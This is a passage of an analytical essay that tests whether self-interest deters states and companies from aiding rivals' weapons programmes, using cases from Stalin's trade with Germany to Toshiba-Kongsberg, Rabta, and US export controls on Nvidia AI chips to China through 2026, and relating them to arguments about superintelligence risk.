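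A government that expects a long war has to ban the sale of more products than one that expects a short war. If it expects the war to end in six months, for example, it can safely sell something that would take two years to make a difference on the battlefield. A state fighting for its survival will probably give up even the trade that its key industries depend on, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, in which Grinberg applies the theory to the war in Ukraine.

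In *Trade in War*, Grinberg (2025) tests the theory on the Crimean War, the two world wars and several wars since 1989. The IMF's *Hope despite Hostility* (2025), an independent review of the book, notes that she chose wars in which such trade should have been least likely. That makes the test demanding, but the sample is small. Historians also have to infer from the records how long each government expected to fight.

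The theory fits the German side of the German-Soviet trade well. Hitler expected a short campaign in the east, and Germany sent goods that would take years to add to Soviet military strength, such as machine tools and a cruiser that Soviet shipyards never finished. The theory fits the Soviet side badly, because the Soviets sent oil, which an army can use within weeks. Soviet deliveries also rose in the spring of 1941, when a government that feared an attack should have been cutting them.

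Stalin's oil sales to Germany may still fit Grinberg's theory, which predicts what leaders will do from what they expect. Stalin plausibly did not expect war that year, and if he thought Germany would be busy with Britain for another year or two, selling it oil was less reckless than it now looks. But this makes the theory much less reassuring, because a leader who follows its logic can still supply an attacker if he misjudges when the attack will come.

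It also doesn't explain the sudden rise in March. Stalin seems to have been trying to keep Hitler friendly, a motive that a theory about revenue and essential goods leaves out. He was probably also wrong to think trade would achieve this, since Grinberg finds that trade is unlikely to deter war even between countries that depend heavily on each other.

Applied to AI, the theory gives some support to both sides. Grinberg holds that the closer a war comes to threatening a state's existence, the more trade the state will give up, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same response from a government that understands superintelligence. But by the same theory, a government that thinks superintelligence is 20 years away will keep selling AI chips, because it will see them as goods that take a long time to become dangerous. It may also resent the cost of stopping. In *The paradox of wartime commerce*,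 a commentary that begins with American calls to decouple from China, Grinberg (2026) criticises costly strategies that do little to make a country less vulnerable.

### Soviet help for China's bomb

In 1954 Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help China with nuclear energy, but not with weapons. Soviet engineers built a research reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing, and Chinese physicists trained at a new institute outside Moscow. Chinese officials repeatedly said that what they really wanted was material for a bomb, but the Soviets did not respond.

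Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, drew on Chinese and Russian archives to explain why this changed in 1957. In June, rivals in the Soviet leadership tried to remove Khrushchev. He defeated them but still had many enemies, so in early July he sent a colleague to China to ask for Mao Zedong's support, which Mao gave. Later that month the Soviet government said it was willing to help with new weapons, and on 15 October the two governments signed an agreement. The Soviet Union promised missiles, equipment for enriching uranium, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

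Khrushchev also got other things from the relationship. China had agreed in 1955 to sell its surplus uranium to the Soviet Union, according to the Nuclear Museum. China also endorsed a Soviet proposal of December 1957 for a pause in nuclear tests. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes Chinese support for Soviet disarmament proposals as given in exchange for nuclear aid, and says it ended when the aid did. But Shen and Xia think Khrushchev's own political position mattered most, and that he gave China weapons technology in return for its political support.

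The Soviet Union tried to stay ahead of China while supplying it. It let its specialists explain only a 1951 bomb design, and the Soviet army had already retired the type of R-2 missile that reached China in December 1957. Nie Rongzhen, who directed the Chinese programme, complained that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated equipment. The policy preserved the Soviet lead, but China didn't need the latest design to become a nuclear power. A chip exporter that sells last year's models to a rival follows much the same policy.

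Only a month after the accord, Mao told a conference in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. Khrushchev was shocked, but the aid continued smoothly for most of the following year.

Soviet nuclear aid to China began to falter in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan, without consulting its ally. Khrushchev had to back China in public but worried that Mao was too belligerent to have nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards an American Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding, and Soviet advisers asked to examine it. China delayed for months and then handed it over without the sensor that guided it. Khrushchev decided to hold back the model bomb promised to China.

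Soviet officials first stalled. They asked China to build a secure storeroom for the model, then said the storeroom wasn't secure enough. According to one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody ordered it sent. Finally, in a letter of 20 June 1959, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) told Beijing that sending a bomb could wreck the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban. Instead, it promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left China by 23 August 1960, with only nine of 30 promised projects complete.

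Historians disagree about why Khrushchev stopped, and the disagreement matters for the argument from self-interest. According to Shen and Xia, Victor Gobarev held that Khrushchev realised Mao might one day turn the bomb on the Soviet Union. They also quote Roland Timerbaev, another Russian writer, who thought Khrushchev feared that China would drag him into a war with the West. Either fear would be an example of self-interest restraining a supplier as proponents say it should, though two years late. Shen and Xia accept that the shelling alarmed Khrushchev, but they also stress that by 1958 he was secure at home and no longer needed Mao's favour. In terms of the supplier's rule from the game-theoretic models, the expected harm had risen and the gain had fallen at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which led him to stop.

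By then China had most of what it needed. Its government code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal, and planned to have atomic weapons in eight years. It tested one on 16 October 1964, little more than five years after the refusal. Shen and Xia argue that China couldn't have done so in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the withdrawal slowed the programme but may have strengthened Mao's resolve. A Soviet diplomat who had served in Beijing later called the refusal a blunder, because it came too late to stop the bomb and gave up Moscow's leverage.

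The Soviet Union suffered both from helping China's nuclear program and from ending that help. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (2009) ranks its refusal to continue among the most important causes of the conflict between the two countries. In 1969 their troops fought on the border, and Moscow was thinking about bombing the nuclear industry that Soviet engineers had helped to build. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack.

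### China's help for Pakistan's bomb

China became a supplier itself about 20 years later. In the early 1980s, by most accounts, it helped Pakistan enrich uranium and gave it a bomb design. China has denied helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and neither government has opened its archives, so some of these claims are better supported than others.

There is strong evidence that China gave Pakistan a bomb design. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in late 2003, it handed over blueprints bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. They contained Chinese text and matched a warhead that China had tested in the 1960s. The State Department had already concluded, in a secret paper of June 1983, that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material and possibly design a weapon.

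The evidence is weaker for the most dramatic claim, that China gave Pakistan 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs. It comes from a written account by Khan that *The Washington Post* published in 2009. Khan was in a position to know, but he had spent several years under house arrest for selling nuclear secrets and had a motive to show that governments did the same. The claim that China tested a bomb for Pakistan in 1990 is weaker still, because it relies mainly on the word of former American weapons officials.

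China probably helped Pakistan mainly because of India, which had fought China in 1962 and was Pakistan's long-standing rival. A nuclear-armed Pakistan would tie down Indian forces without risking Chinese soldiers, and the danger would fall mostly on India. According to Khan, China also received European centrifuge technology in return, which he had stolen while working in the Netherlands.

American governments objected repeatedly, but in the 1980s they also needed Pakistan's help in the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, which weakened their warnings. The harm to China came later and was moderate. Khan passed the Chinese design to at least one country that China had not chosen. China's help had strengthened Pakistan against India, but when India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, its prime minister cited that help among the reasons in a letter to President Clinton.

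China's nuclear aid to Pakistan seems to have faded in the 1990s, when China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One sale shows how loosely Beijing controlled this aid. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for use in centrifuges for roughly $70,000. The Clinton administration concluded it could not show that China's leaders had knowingly approved the sale. In May 1996, facing possible American sanctions, China publicly promised not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit.

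### Russia and North Korea since 2023

Russia voted for UN sanctions after each of North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It knew it wanted North Korea contained, but it changed course when its war in Ukraine left it short of ammunition. By October 2023 the White House was warning that the two countries were building a military partnership (Robertson, 2023, *Russia, North Korea expanding military partnership, White House says*). In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, and in June the two countries signed a treaty of mutual defence.

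Russia has clearly gained from North Korea's support. *All the Way With Moscow* (Lim and Lee, 2026) notes that North Korea has contributed substantial arms since the war in Ukraine began. It has supplied artillery shells and ballistic missiles, and its troops have fought for Russia in the Kursk region. Ukrainian intelligence put the North Korean contingent in Russia at 8,500 in late 2026 and its total losses at 7,058 killed and wounded.

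It is harder to establish what Russia has given North Korea in return, because most of the claims come from Russia's opponents. In October 2026 General Xavier Brunson, who commands American forces in South Korea, said that Russia had supplied equipment for jamming communications and navigation. *North Korea's evolving threat goes beyond missiles as Russia ties deepen* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports his claim and cites a South Korean analyst who found it plausible but did not confirm any particular transfer. The same month, Ukraine's president said that Russia had given North Korea technology for jet-powered drones, according to BlackSeaNews' *РФ делится с Северной Кореей критическими военными технологиями*.

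Russia may be helping North Korea with missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. TSN's *Ракети з ядерним потенціалом і рої дронів*, a Ukrainian summary of a *New York Times* report, describes Russia giving North Korea data on how North Korean weapons perform in combat. An analyst quoted there thinks this has made the missiles more accurate. None of these reports describes Russia supplying warhead designs or fissile material. Perhaps Russia has refused to supply them, but it could also have done so without anyone outside noticing.

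So far other countries have suffered most of the harm. A retired South Korean general told The Korea Times that combat experience could make North Korean troops more willing to take risks along the border. In October 2026 North Korea tested a missile that it said could carry a nuclear warhead, and five days later South Korea tested a hypersonic ballistic missile for the first time. An arms race in Korea is a problem for Russia, which borders North Korea, but running out of shells would be a much bigger one.

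The partnership became strained in late October 2026, after a Russian deputy foreign minister offended North Korea's government by saying that Moscow would help ease tensions between the two Koreas. Ukrainian military intelligence said that Kim Jong Un responded by suspending deliveries of missiles and shells and restricting Russian military transport aircraft's use of North Korean airspace, according to UNN's *Kim Jong Un suspended military aid to Russia*. UA.News' *Military aid to Russia from North Korea has been halted* gives more detail but relies on the same agency, which has an interest in reporting quarrels between Ukraine's enemies.

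If the report is accurate, it was North Korea that stopped sending aid. Russia had asked for as many as 50,000 troops, and Kim had not agreed. Eurasia Review's *Russia And North Korea*, an opinion piece from late November, argues that the alliance will last only if each side respects the other's priorities. Russia's need for ammunition gives its weaker partner leverage. People who hope that chip exporters could use their sales to make a buyer more careful usually assume that the buyer needs the trade more than the exporter does, which will sometimes be wrong.

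### The plant South Korea never got

Other dangerous sales did not go through. In 1975 a French company agreed to build South Korea a small plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. President Park Chung-hee had started a secret weapons programme a few years earlier, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from his country. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976, before France had built anything.

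France's own fear of a South Korean bomb played little part in stopping the sale. South Korea was on the other side of the world and friendly with Paris, so its having a bomb would have done France almost no harm, and the French government had been willing to sell. The United States, by contrast, had soldiers in Korea and risked being drawn into any nuclear crisis there.

The United States put most of its pressure on South Korea, the buyer. About 40,000 American troops were still defending the country, and American loans were paying for its nuclear power stations. American diplomats told Park's government that the reprocessing plant would endanger the whole relationship. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also made difficulties. Park gave up the plant, and American intelligence later concluded that he suspended the weapons work at the end of 1976.

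France was selling a similar plant to Pakistan at the time, and the United States objected to that sale too. But Pakistan depended much less on Washington and refused to cancel. France backed out in 1978, after pressure and growing doubts of its own, but by then Pakistan had received most of the designs. The two sales had the same supplier, nearly the same technology and the same country objecting. The sale that ended early and cleanly was the one where the United States could threaten to withhold something the buyer badly needed.

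American self-interest therefore did prevent dangerous aid, but it did so by giving the United States a reason to intervene in another state's sale. This supports the case for monitoring and penalties. It is less reassuring if the recipient has no protector, or if the protector is the seller.

### How far the cases apply to AI

China could help Pakistan build nuclear weapons because they would be pointed at India. Proponents of the argument from self-interest say that uncontrolled superintelligence is different because nobody could point it at anyone. If they are right, the most common strategic reason for nuclear aid, weakening an enemy, doesn't apply to superintelligence, because the project would also destroy the state that supported it.

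Because of this difference, the nuclear record should not be treated as a forecast for AI. But the difference gives leaders a reason to withhold aid only if they expect the AI to be uncontrollable. A leader who expects a partner to keep control of its superintelligence would see an extraordinarily powerful weapon in friendly hands and reason much as China did about Pakistan.

Critics can also answer that suppliers have misjudged dangers to themselves. Stalin wanted to survive, but he increased deliveries to Germany even after his own agents warned him about the German army massing on his border. That danger was far easier to recognise than a flaw in a foreign laboratory's training methods. Khrushchev heard Mao talk calmly about the death of half of humanity and kept helping him for months.

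Proponents might reply that Stalin's situation was unusual. Hitler was deceiving him, and Stalin had some reason to think that cutting off supplies would provoke the attack he feared. He had also terrorised the officials who might have contradicted him. A government that listens to its scientists could do better, particularly if the dangers of AI are public knowledge. These are fair points, and one dictator's mistake can't show how often leaders make such mistakes, but it does show that a leader who wants to survive can still fail to see a threat in time.

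The effect of cutting off aid also depends on the kind of aid. The Soviet refusal of 1959 came too late to keep China from building a bomb, because trained physicists and working factories remained after the advisers left. AI chips become outdated quickly, so a government that regrets selling them can do more by stopping than Khrushchev could. Experts, published methods and chipmaking tools are more like the Soviet training because they stay useful for longer.

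Suppliers in these cases also had a chance to correct their mistakes. The Soviet Union survived the invasion of 1941, though with enormous loss of life, and it was later able to recall its engineers from China. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no government to learn from it. Proponents take this as a reason for leaders to be far more careful with AI, but it also means leaders would have to get the decision right without the painful experience that usually makes them careful.

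Finally, aid leaves much more evidence than refusal: contracts, factories and sometimes a nuclear test, rather than perhaps one memo in a closed archive. Some states never ask for help because they know they would be refused. Shen and Xia mention that Stalin refused to let a Chinese delegation tour his nuclear sites in 1949, and that Soviet negotiators declined in 1957 to share material on nuclear-powered submarines. Historians found both refusals because they were studying a country that later received a great deal of help. When a supplier refused everything, there is usually no such history to write, so a list of famous cases will make great powers look more willing to help than they are. Undiscovered aid biases the record in the other direction, by an unknown amount.

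## Companies that supplied weapons programmes

The Chinese state company that sold Pakistan ring magnets exposed China to possible American sanctions for one small order. Companies can want to make sales that leave their own countries worse off, because they keep the payment while other people bear most of the harm. If a toolmaker equips a hostile navy, taxpayers at home pay for extra defences and sailors face more danger.

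A company's losses are also limited. Shareholders can lose everything they invested, but victims usually can't claim the shareholders' other property. A firm may therefore accept a risk that its government would refuse, as in the earlier example of a firm with at most $5 trillion to lose. Managers may have even less at stake, since a sales director can collect a bonus for this year's order and retire before anyone learns what the customer did with the goods.

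A company may also expect a competitor to take any order it refuses. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes an American firm, Cyril Bath, that applied in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers, then relented because France offered similar ones. But the sale was blocked by Cocom, the committee through which the United States, its main European allies and Japan restricted exports to communist countries. French exporters had shipped comparable presses without asking Cocom, so the Soviet Union got its presses and only the American company lost business.

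Governments can discourage such sales by fining companies, imprisoning managers and withdrawing export rights, and customers may leave after a scandal. A company might also refuse to equip a future competitor, though this rarely matters in the weapons trade. A Soviet shipyard, for example, would not have competed with a Japanese toolmaker. This concern could matter more for AI chips, since some buyers also design chips.

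### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Around 1980 a spy ring in the US Navy told the Soviet Union that the Americans were tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Soviet buyers then looked for machine tools that could make quieter propellers. In 1981 they found Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company 50.8 percent owned by the electronics group Toshiba. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four two-storey milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers and software that controlled them.

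King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) adds that Toshiba Machine's second sale, in 1983, was of four smaller machines for $10.7 million. It puts Kongsberg's business at $10.4 million, but the two figures are so close that they may have been confused.

Both companies obtained export licences by giving their governments false information, so someone at each firm knew that the sale was forbidden. It is less clear how many people knew about the submarines. Toshiba maintained that few employees at its subsidiary understood what the machines could do and that nobody at the parent company knew of the deal. Investigators thought more people knew than Toshiba claimed. Wrubel cites a press report that Toshiba Machine's managers burned incriminating files after the authorities discovered the sale. According to King's College London, investigators were reluctant to look further into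 Kongsberg because of its links to the state.

Norway bordered the Soviet Union and depended on NATO for its defence, so it had an obvious interest in stopping a sale like this, yet its government owned the seller. Japan relied on the US Navy, but its export controls rested largely on trusting companies to fill in their applications truthfully, according to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. Japanese newspapers alleged that trade ministry officials had helped Toshiba Machine get round the rules.

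The deal stayed secret for more than four years. According to Japanese officials, an employee of the small trading firm that had introduced the buyer demanded money for his silence and wrote to Cocom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the deal from a series of other clues. The public learned of it in the spring of 1987.

One Pentagon official thought the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of work on propellers, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to recover its advantage. A US senator claimed that the distance at which NATO could hear Soviet submarines had fallen from 200 miles to 10.

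Japan disputed the American view, and there are good reasons to doubt the larger figures. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were running, and Soviet engineers had made advances of their own. American officials also changed their minds about the machines, and came to think that the smaller ones had made the submarine propellers and the larger ones had made propellers for aircraft carriers. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage, which is too wide to be very useful. But even the lowest figure is about 35 times what Toshiba Machine received for the two sales.

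Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London values the banned exports at more than $100 million, or 12 percent of the company's total exports, and quotes a Japanese official who thought that only bankruptcy could have been tougher than the ban. Police arrested two employees, and the company's president and three other executives resigned. The chairman and president of the parent company also stepped down, although they denied knowing about the deal.

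If Toshiba Machine's profit margin was the same on the sales it gained and the sales it lost, the ban cost it at least three and a half times what it had earned. A company that foresaw only that penalty would still have expected to profit on average if it put the chance of discovery below about 28 percent. The authorities may have found out only because of a blackmailer, so a cynical manager could have put the chance much lower.

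The main danger to the parent company was in the United States, where it made about a tenth of its sales. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol and proposed to shut the company out of the American market. The administration had already taken milder steps, such as auditing Toshiba's internal controls and declining to renew a subsidiary's distribution licence, according to a paper in the CIA's declassified files (1987). It also argued that the real problem was weak national control systems, in a text published by the Reagan Library (1987). In 1988 Congress settled on a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and on federal purchases from the whole group. American firms that relied on Toshiba's components had lobbied against broader sanctions, which suggests that a large supplier can be hard to punish because its customers suffer too.

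Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager with giving false information and barred Kongsberg from further business with the Soviet bloc. The scandal also threatened a contract to supply missiles to the US Navy, which mattered far more to Kongsberg's future than selling a few controllers.

### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

In 1984 Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, who ran the West German chemical company Imhausen-Chemie, accepted a contract from Libya for a factory at Rabta. The factory was officially for pharmaceuticals and insecticides, but its real purpose was to make chemical weapons. Allied intelligence later estimated that it would be able to make one to three tonnes of the nerve agent sarin a day.

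Time's *West Germany The Wages of Death* puts the contract at $150 million and the company's profit at $12 million. According to Time, Hippenstiel-Imhausen admitted at his trial that he had realised soon after accepting the contract that the plant was for nerve gas, and had carried on. JTA's *West German Gets Five Year Sentence for Helping Libya with Chemical Plant* reports instead that he admitted the illegal sales but would not say whether he knew their purpose. The judge concluded that he had knowingly supplied a plant suitable for making poison gas.

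West Germany's federal government later gave parliament a dated list of the warnings it had received (Bundesregierung, 1989). In July 1985 its embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that an Imhausen project, supposedly for Hong Kong, was really meant for Libya and might involve poison gas. According to the tip, the customer had asked for glass pipes instead of steel. West German intelligence replied that glass pipes proved nothing and that many German companies could build such a plant. In January 1988 it still believed that no West German firm had helped build Rabta.

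That May, the American embassy named Imhausen in a note to the foreign ministry. The finance ministry, which was responsible for customs, decided the note was too vague to justify an audit. Customs investigators began discreet inquiries in August, and in November the director of the CIA briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl in person. Officials ordered an audit on 29 December because they expected the story to appear in the press, which it did within days.

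The auditors started on 2 January 1989 and reported three days later that they had found no illegal exports to Libya. A second audit found that Imhausen had sold plans and know-how for a chemical plant for 32.4 million Deutschmarks, but hadn't needed a licence. West German law at the time didn't make it a crime for a German engineer to help build a chemical weapons plant abroad. The government insisted that it had never tolerated the exports. It blamed gaps in the law and the difficulty of watching about 15 million export shipments a year.

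The American senator Jesse Helms (1989), in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, blamed West Germany's failure to stop the exports on unwillingness. He counted 24 West German intelligence reports on Libya's chemical weapons since 1980 and argued that officials knew their superiors didn't want to hear accusations against exporters. His evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because many of the reports named no German company and some gave the wrong location for the plant. But it is hard to explain by gaps in the law why the foreign ministry did not tell its own minister about the American note of May 1988 until January 1989. Helms also said that Salzgitter, a government-owned company, had assigned 45 engineers to design the plant. If so, state ownership was no more of a safeguard in West Germany than in Norway.

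Prosecutors opened a formal investigation on 13 January 1989. In March 1990 they announced that the plant's only purpose was to make chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aim of Libya Plant Was Poison Gas* (1990). That June a court sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison for export offences and tax evasion, the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Guilty in Libyan Plant Case* (1990) reported. Because the law was weak, prosecutors could not bring a more serious charge.

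The following year, the company's chief chemist was sentenced to 16 months and fined more than $100,000, and an engineer was sentenced to 14 months and fined $45,000. Another designer got a suspended sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* adds that the chemist still faced charges of misrepresenting the project to win government research money, so West German taxpayers may have helped pay for it.

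Libya could easily find companies to sell it pumps or windows, but replacing Imhausen, which understood the whole Rabta plant, would have taken time. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* cites published reports that private companies from a dozen countries helped to build the plant. But in January 1989 American and West German experts agreed that Libya could neither finish it nor repair recent damage to it without outside help. The plant still lacked a control system, which an Imhausen subsidiary was supposed to deliver. Libya had already received enough help to make some chemical weapons, and in 2004 it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas.

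### Whether disaster is bad for business

Neither company had much to fear from the weapons, because Soviet submarines threatened NATO and Libyan gas threatened Libya's neighbours. An AI company might have more reason for caution, because a disaster caused by its product could drive away its customers and bankrupt it. On this view, owners who want to protect their investment will avoid catastrophic risks without anyone forcing them to.

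Regulators once relied on similar reasoning about banks. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve until 2006, told Congress during the 2008 financial crisis that he had been wrong to expect banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Bankers had strong reasons to avoid ruin, but many misjudged the risk or earned large bonuses before the losses arrived.

A company can also take too much risk without misjudging anything. The American economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 article on the "judgment-proof problem", which arises when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $10 billion, but the company's average loss is only $100 million. If a precaution would remove the risk for $200 million, the benefit to society would be 50 times the cost,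 but the company would save money on average by skipping it.

Wrubel puts the Toshiba group's total assets in 1985 at a little over $17.5 billion. Even if a court had seized all of them, they would not have covered the Pentagon's estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion, and the subsidiary that made the sale was worth far less.

Lawsuits are likely to restrain suppliers even less than developers. Victims of an AI disaster would have to show that particular chips or data centres contributed to it, and the supplier would reply that the developer had made the dangerous decisions. If the developer was in another country, the victims might be unable to obtain the evidence.

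Governments can reduce the problem by requiring companies to carry insurance, so that an insurer charges them for the risk in advance. But no insurer could pay for the worst disasters either. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. This works only if small accidents happen first. Shavell's work supports safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, since a company can follow them even if it couldn't pay for a disaster.

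Governments have also weakened liability on purpose. In 1957 the US Congress limited what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident, because private firms were unwilling to build reactors without a limit. A government that wants a leading AI industry could be tempted to do the same.

Liability can't deter a company from making a sale that leads to human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Only the managers' fear of dying could stop the sale, as in the earlier case of the ally's laboratory. The weapons cases don't show whether that fear would be enough, since nobody at Toshiba Machine or Imhausen expected to die from what the company sold. These cases are better evidence about disasters that a supplier's managers expect to survive.

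### What changed after the penalties

Japan acted quickly once the Toshiba scandal became public, partly because of heavy American pressure, according to The Christian Science Monitor. It raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. The trade ministry planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Many Japanese companies hired outside lawyers to look for other violations, and the carmaker Nissan set up a committee to prevent them. This shows that the scandal frightened companies that had not yet come under suspicion, but it doesn't show how many illegal sales they later refused.

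The German record after Rabta is more discouraging. According to the Bundesregierung's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), a reply to parliamentary questions, Germany introduced severe penalties for anyone who helped a programme for weapons of mass destruction, even if only through recklessness. Exporters now needed a licence for any product intended for such a programme, even if it was on no control list. The government also wrote to every company it knew to have been connected with Rabta, warning that Libya might try to buy equipment for a second plant.

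Some Germans supplied Libya anyway. Three businessmen sold it equipment in the early 1990s, including a device used in making poison gas, and earned 12 million marks, according to DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008). Two went to prison in 1997. The third fled to Lebanon and, DW reported, received a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 euros in 2008. Another businessman was sentenced in March 1995 for offences including an attempted export to Libya, and again in October 1996 for supplying Libya from a third country. In a separate case, the Mail & Guardian reported that a man who helped install equipment at a Libyan chemical weapons plant went to prison and had to forfeit 200,000 Swiss francs.

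Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, supplied Libya's nuclear programme between 1999 and 2003 despite the risk of a long prison sentence. The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes* reports that he faced up to 15 years and received five and a half, and that the judge found he had known about Libya's nuclear ambitions. The Arms Control Association, however, says the authorities could not prove he was knowingly involved in the weapons programme. It adds that he would probably serve no more time because of the time he had already spent in custody.

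These cases don't prove that the tougher laws failed. Stricter laws and more investigators produce more convictions even if fewer people break the rules, and companies' refusals leave as little trace as governments' do. Prosecutors still struggled to prove what sellers knew. In 1993 they dropped a case over tunnelling equipment worth 3.4 million marks because they found no evidence that the exporter knew of any link to a chemical weapons plant.

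Most of the later offenders were individuals or small trading firms with no famous brand to protect and no large export business to lose, so the penalties that hurt Toshiba most would have had little effect on them. This is another example of the judgment-proof problem. Even if penalties deter a large manufacturer, a government may still have the harder job of policing the small dealers who resell the manufacturer's products.

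## American AI chips for Chinese companies, 2022 to 2026

The gap between a company's profit and its country's risk can be much wider with AI chips than it was with milling machines. Since 2022 American officials have been deciding which of Nvidia's chips Chinese companies may buy, and have changed their minds several times. This case comes closer than any other to showing whether a great power will supply a rival's AI projects. Most of the decisions go through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, needs the same licences.

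### Controls and gaps, 2022 to 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022. They added high-performance AI chips to the list of controlled goods and required licences for items going to supercomputers or chip factories in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. In a later release, BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". So the controls were meant from the start to keep the United States from losing ground relative to China.

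The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, and sold those to China. In October 2023 BIS replaced that measure with performance density, roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that the new rules covered weaker chips than before and required exporters to notify the government about some chips just under the limit. The rules also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to make it harder to buy chips through intermediaries. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. All of this was legal, but a company that wants to keep a market will evidently design its products to fit just within the limits of a security rule.

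In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. This AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and covered the weights of some closed AI models. Exporters generally had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

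Dropping the rule may also have ended enforcement of older restrictions on Chinese companies abroad. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours strict controls, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that the Biden administration had folded those restrictions into the new rule. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could then apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's newest chips, which nobody in China could legally buy. BIS did not state publicly that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026. If Feith is right, the United States let a rival's companies buy its best chips for about a year, possibly without anyone having decided to. Whether that counts as aid depends on whether officials knowingly let the sales through.

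### The decision to sell the H200

The Trump administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15 percent of the sales (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). On 8 December President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but Feith calls it far beyond anything China can produce at scale. Trump continued to say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips should not go to China.

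That autumn the administration also suspended an export control in return for access to rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets. In September 2025 BIS had extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one, so that listed companies could not buy through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced limits on rare earth exports. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, China suspended its limits and BIS suspended the ownership rule for a year, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). American factories needed the magnets at once, whereas nobody could say what harm the subsidiaries might do or when. The administration chose the immediate benefit, as many governments would have.

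BIS put the December announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which meant that they would normally refuse. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would instead decide case by case for chips up to roughly the level of the H200. To qualify, an exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

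- the sale would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers;
- total shipments of that chip to China would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its own customers, so that forbidden users could not rent the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples before export.

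According to the rule's explanatory text, the conditions are intended to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. They also help American buyers, who would otherwise compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. The laboratory tests only the chip, and none of the conditions covers what models the buyer will train, whether it tests those models for danger, or how it would shut one down.

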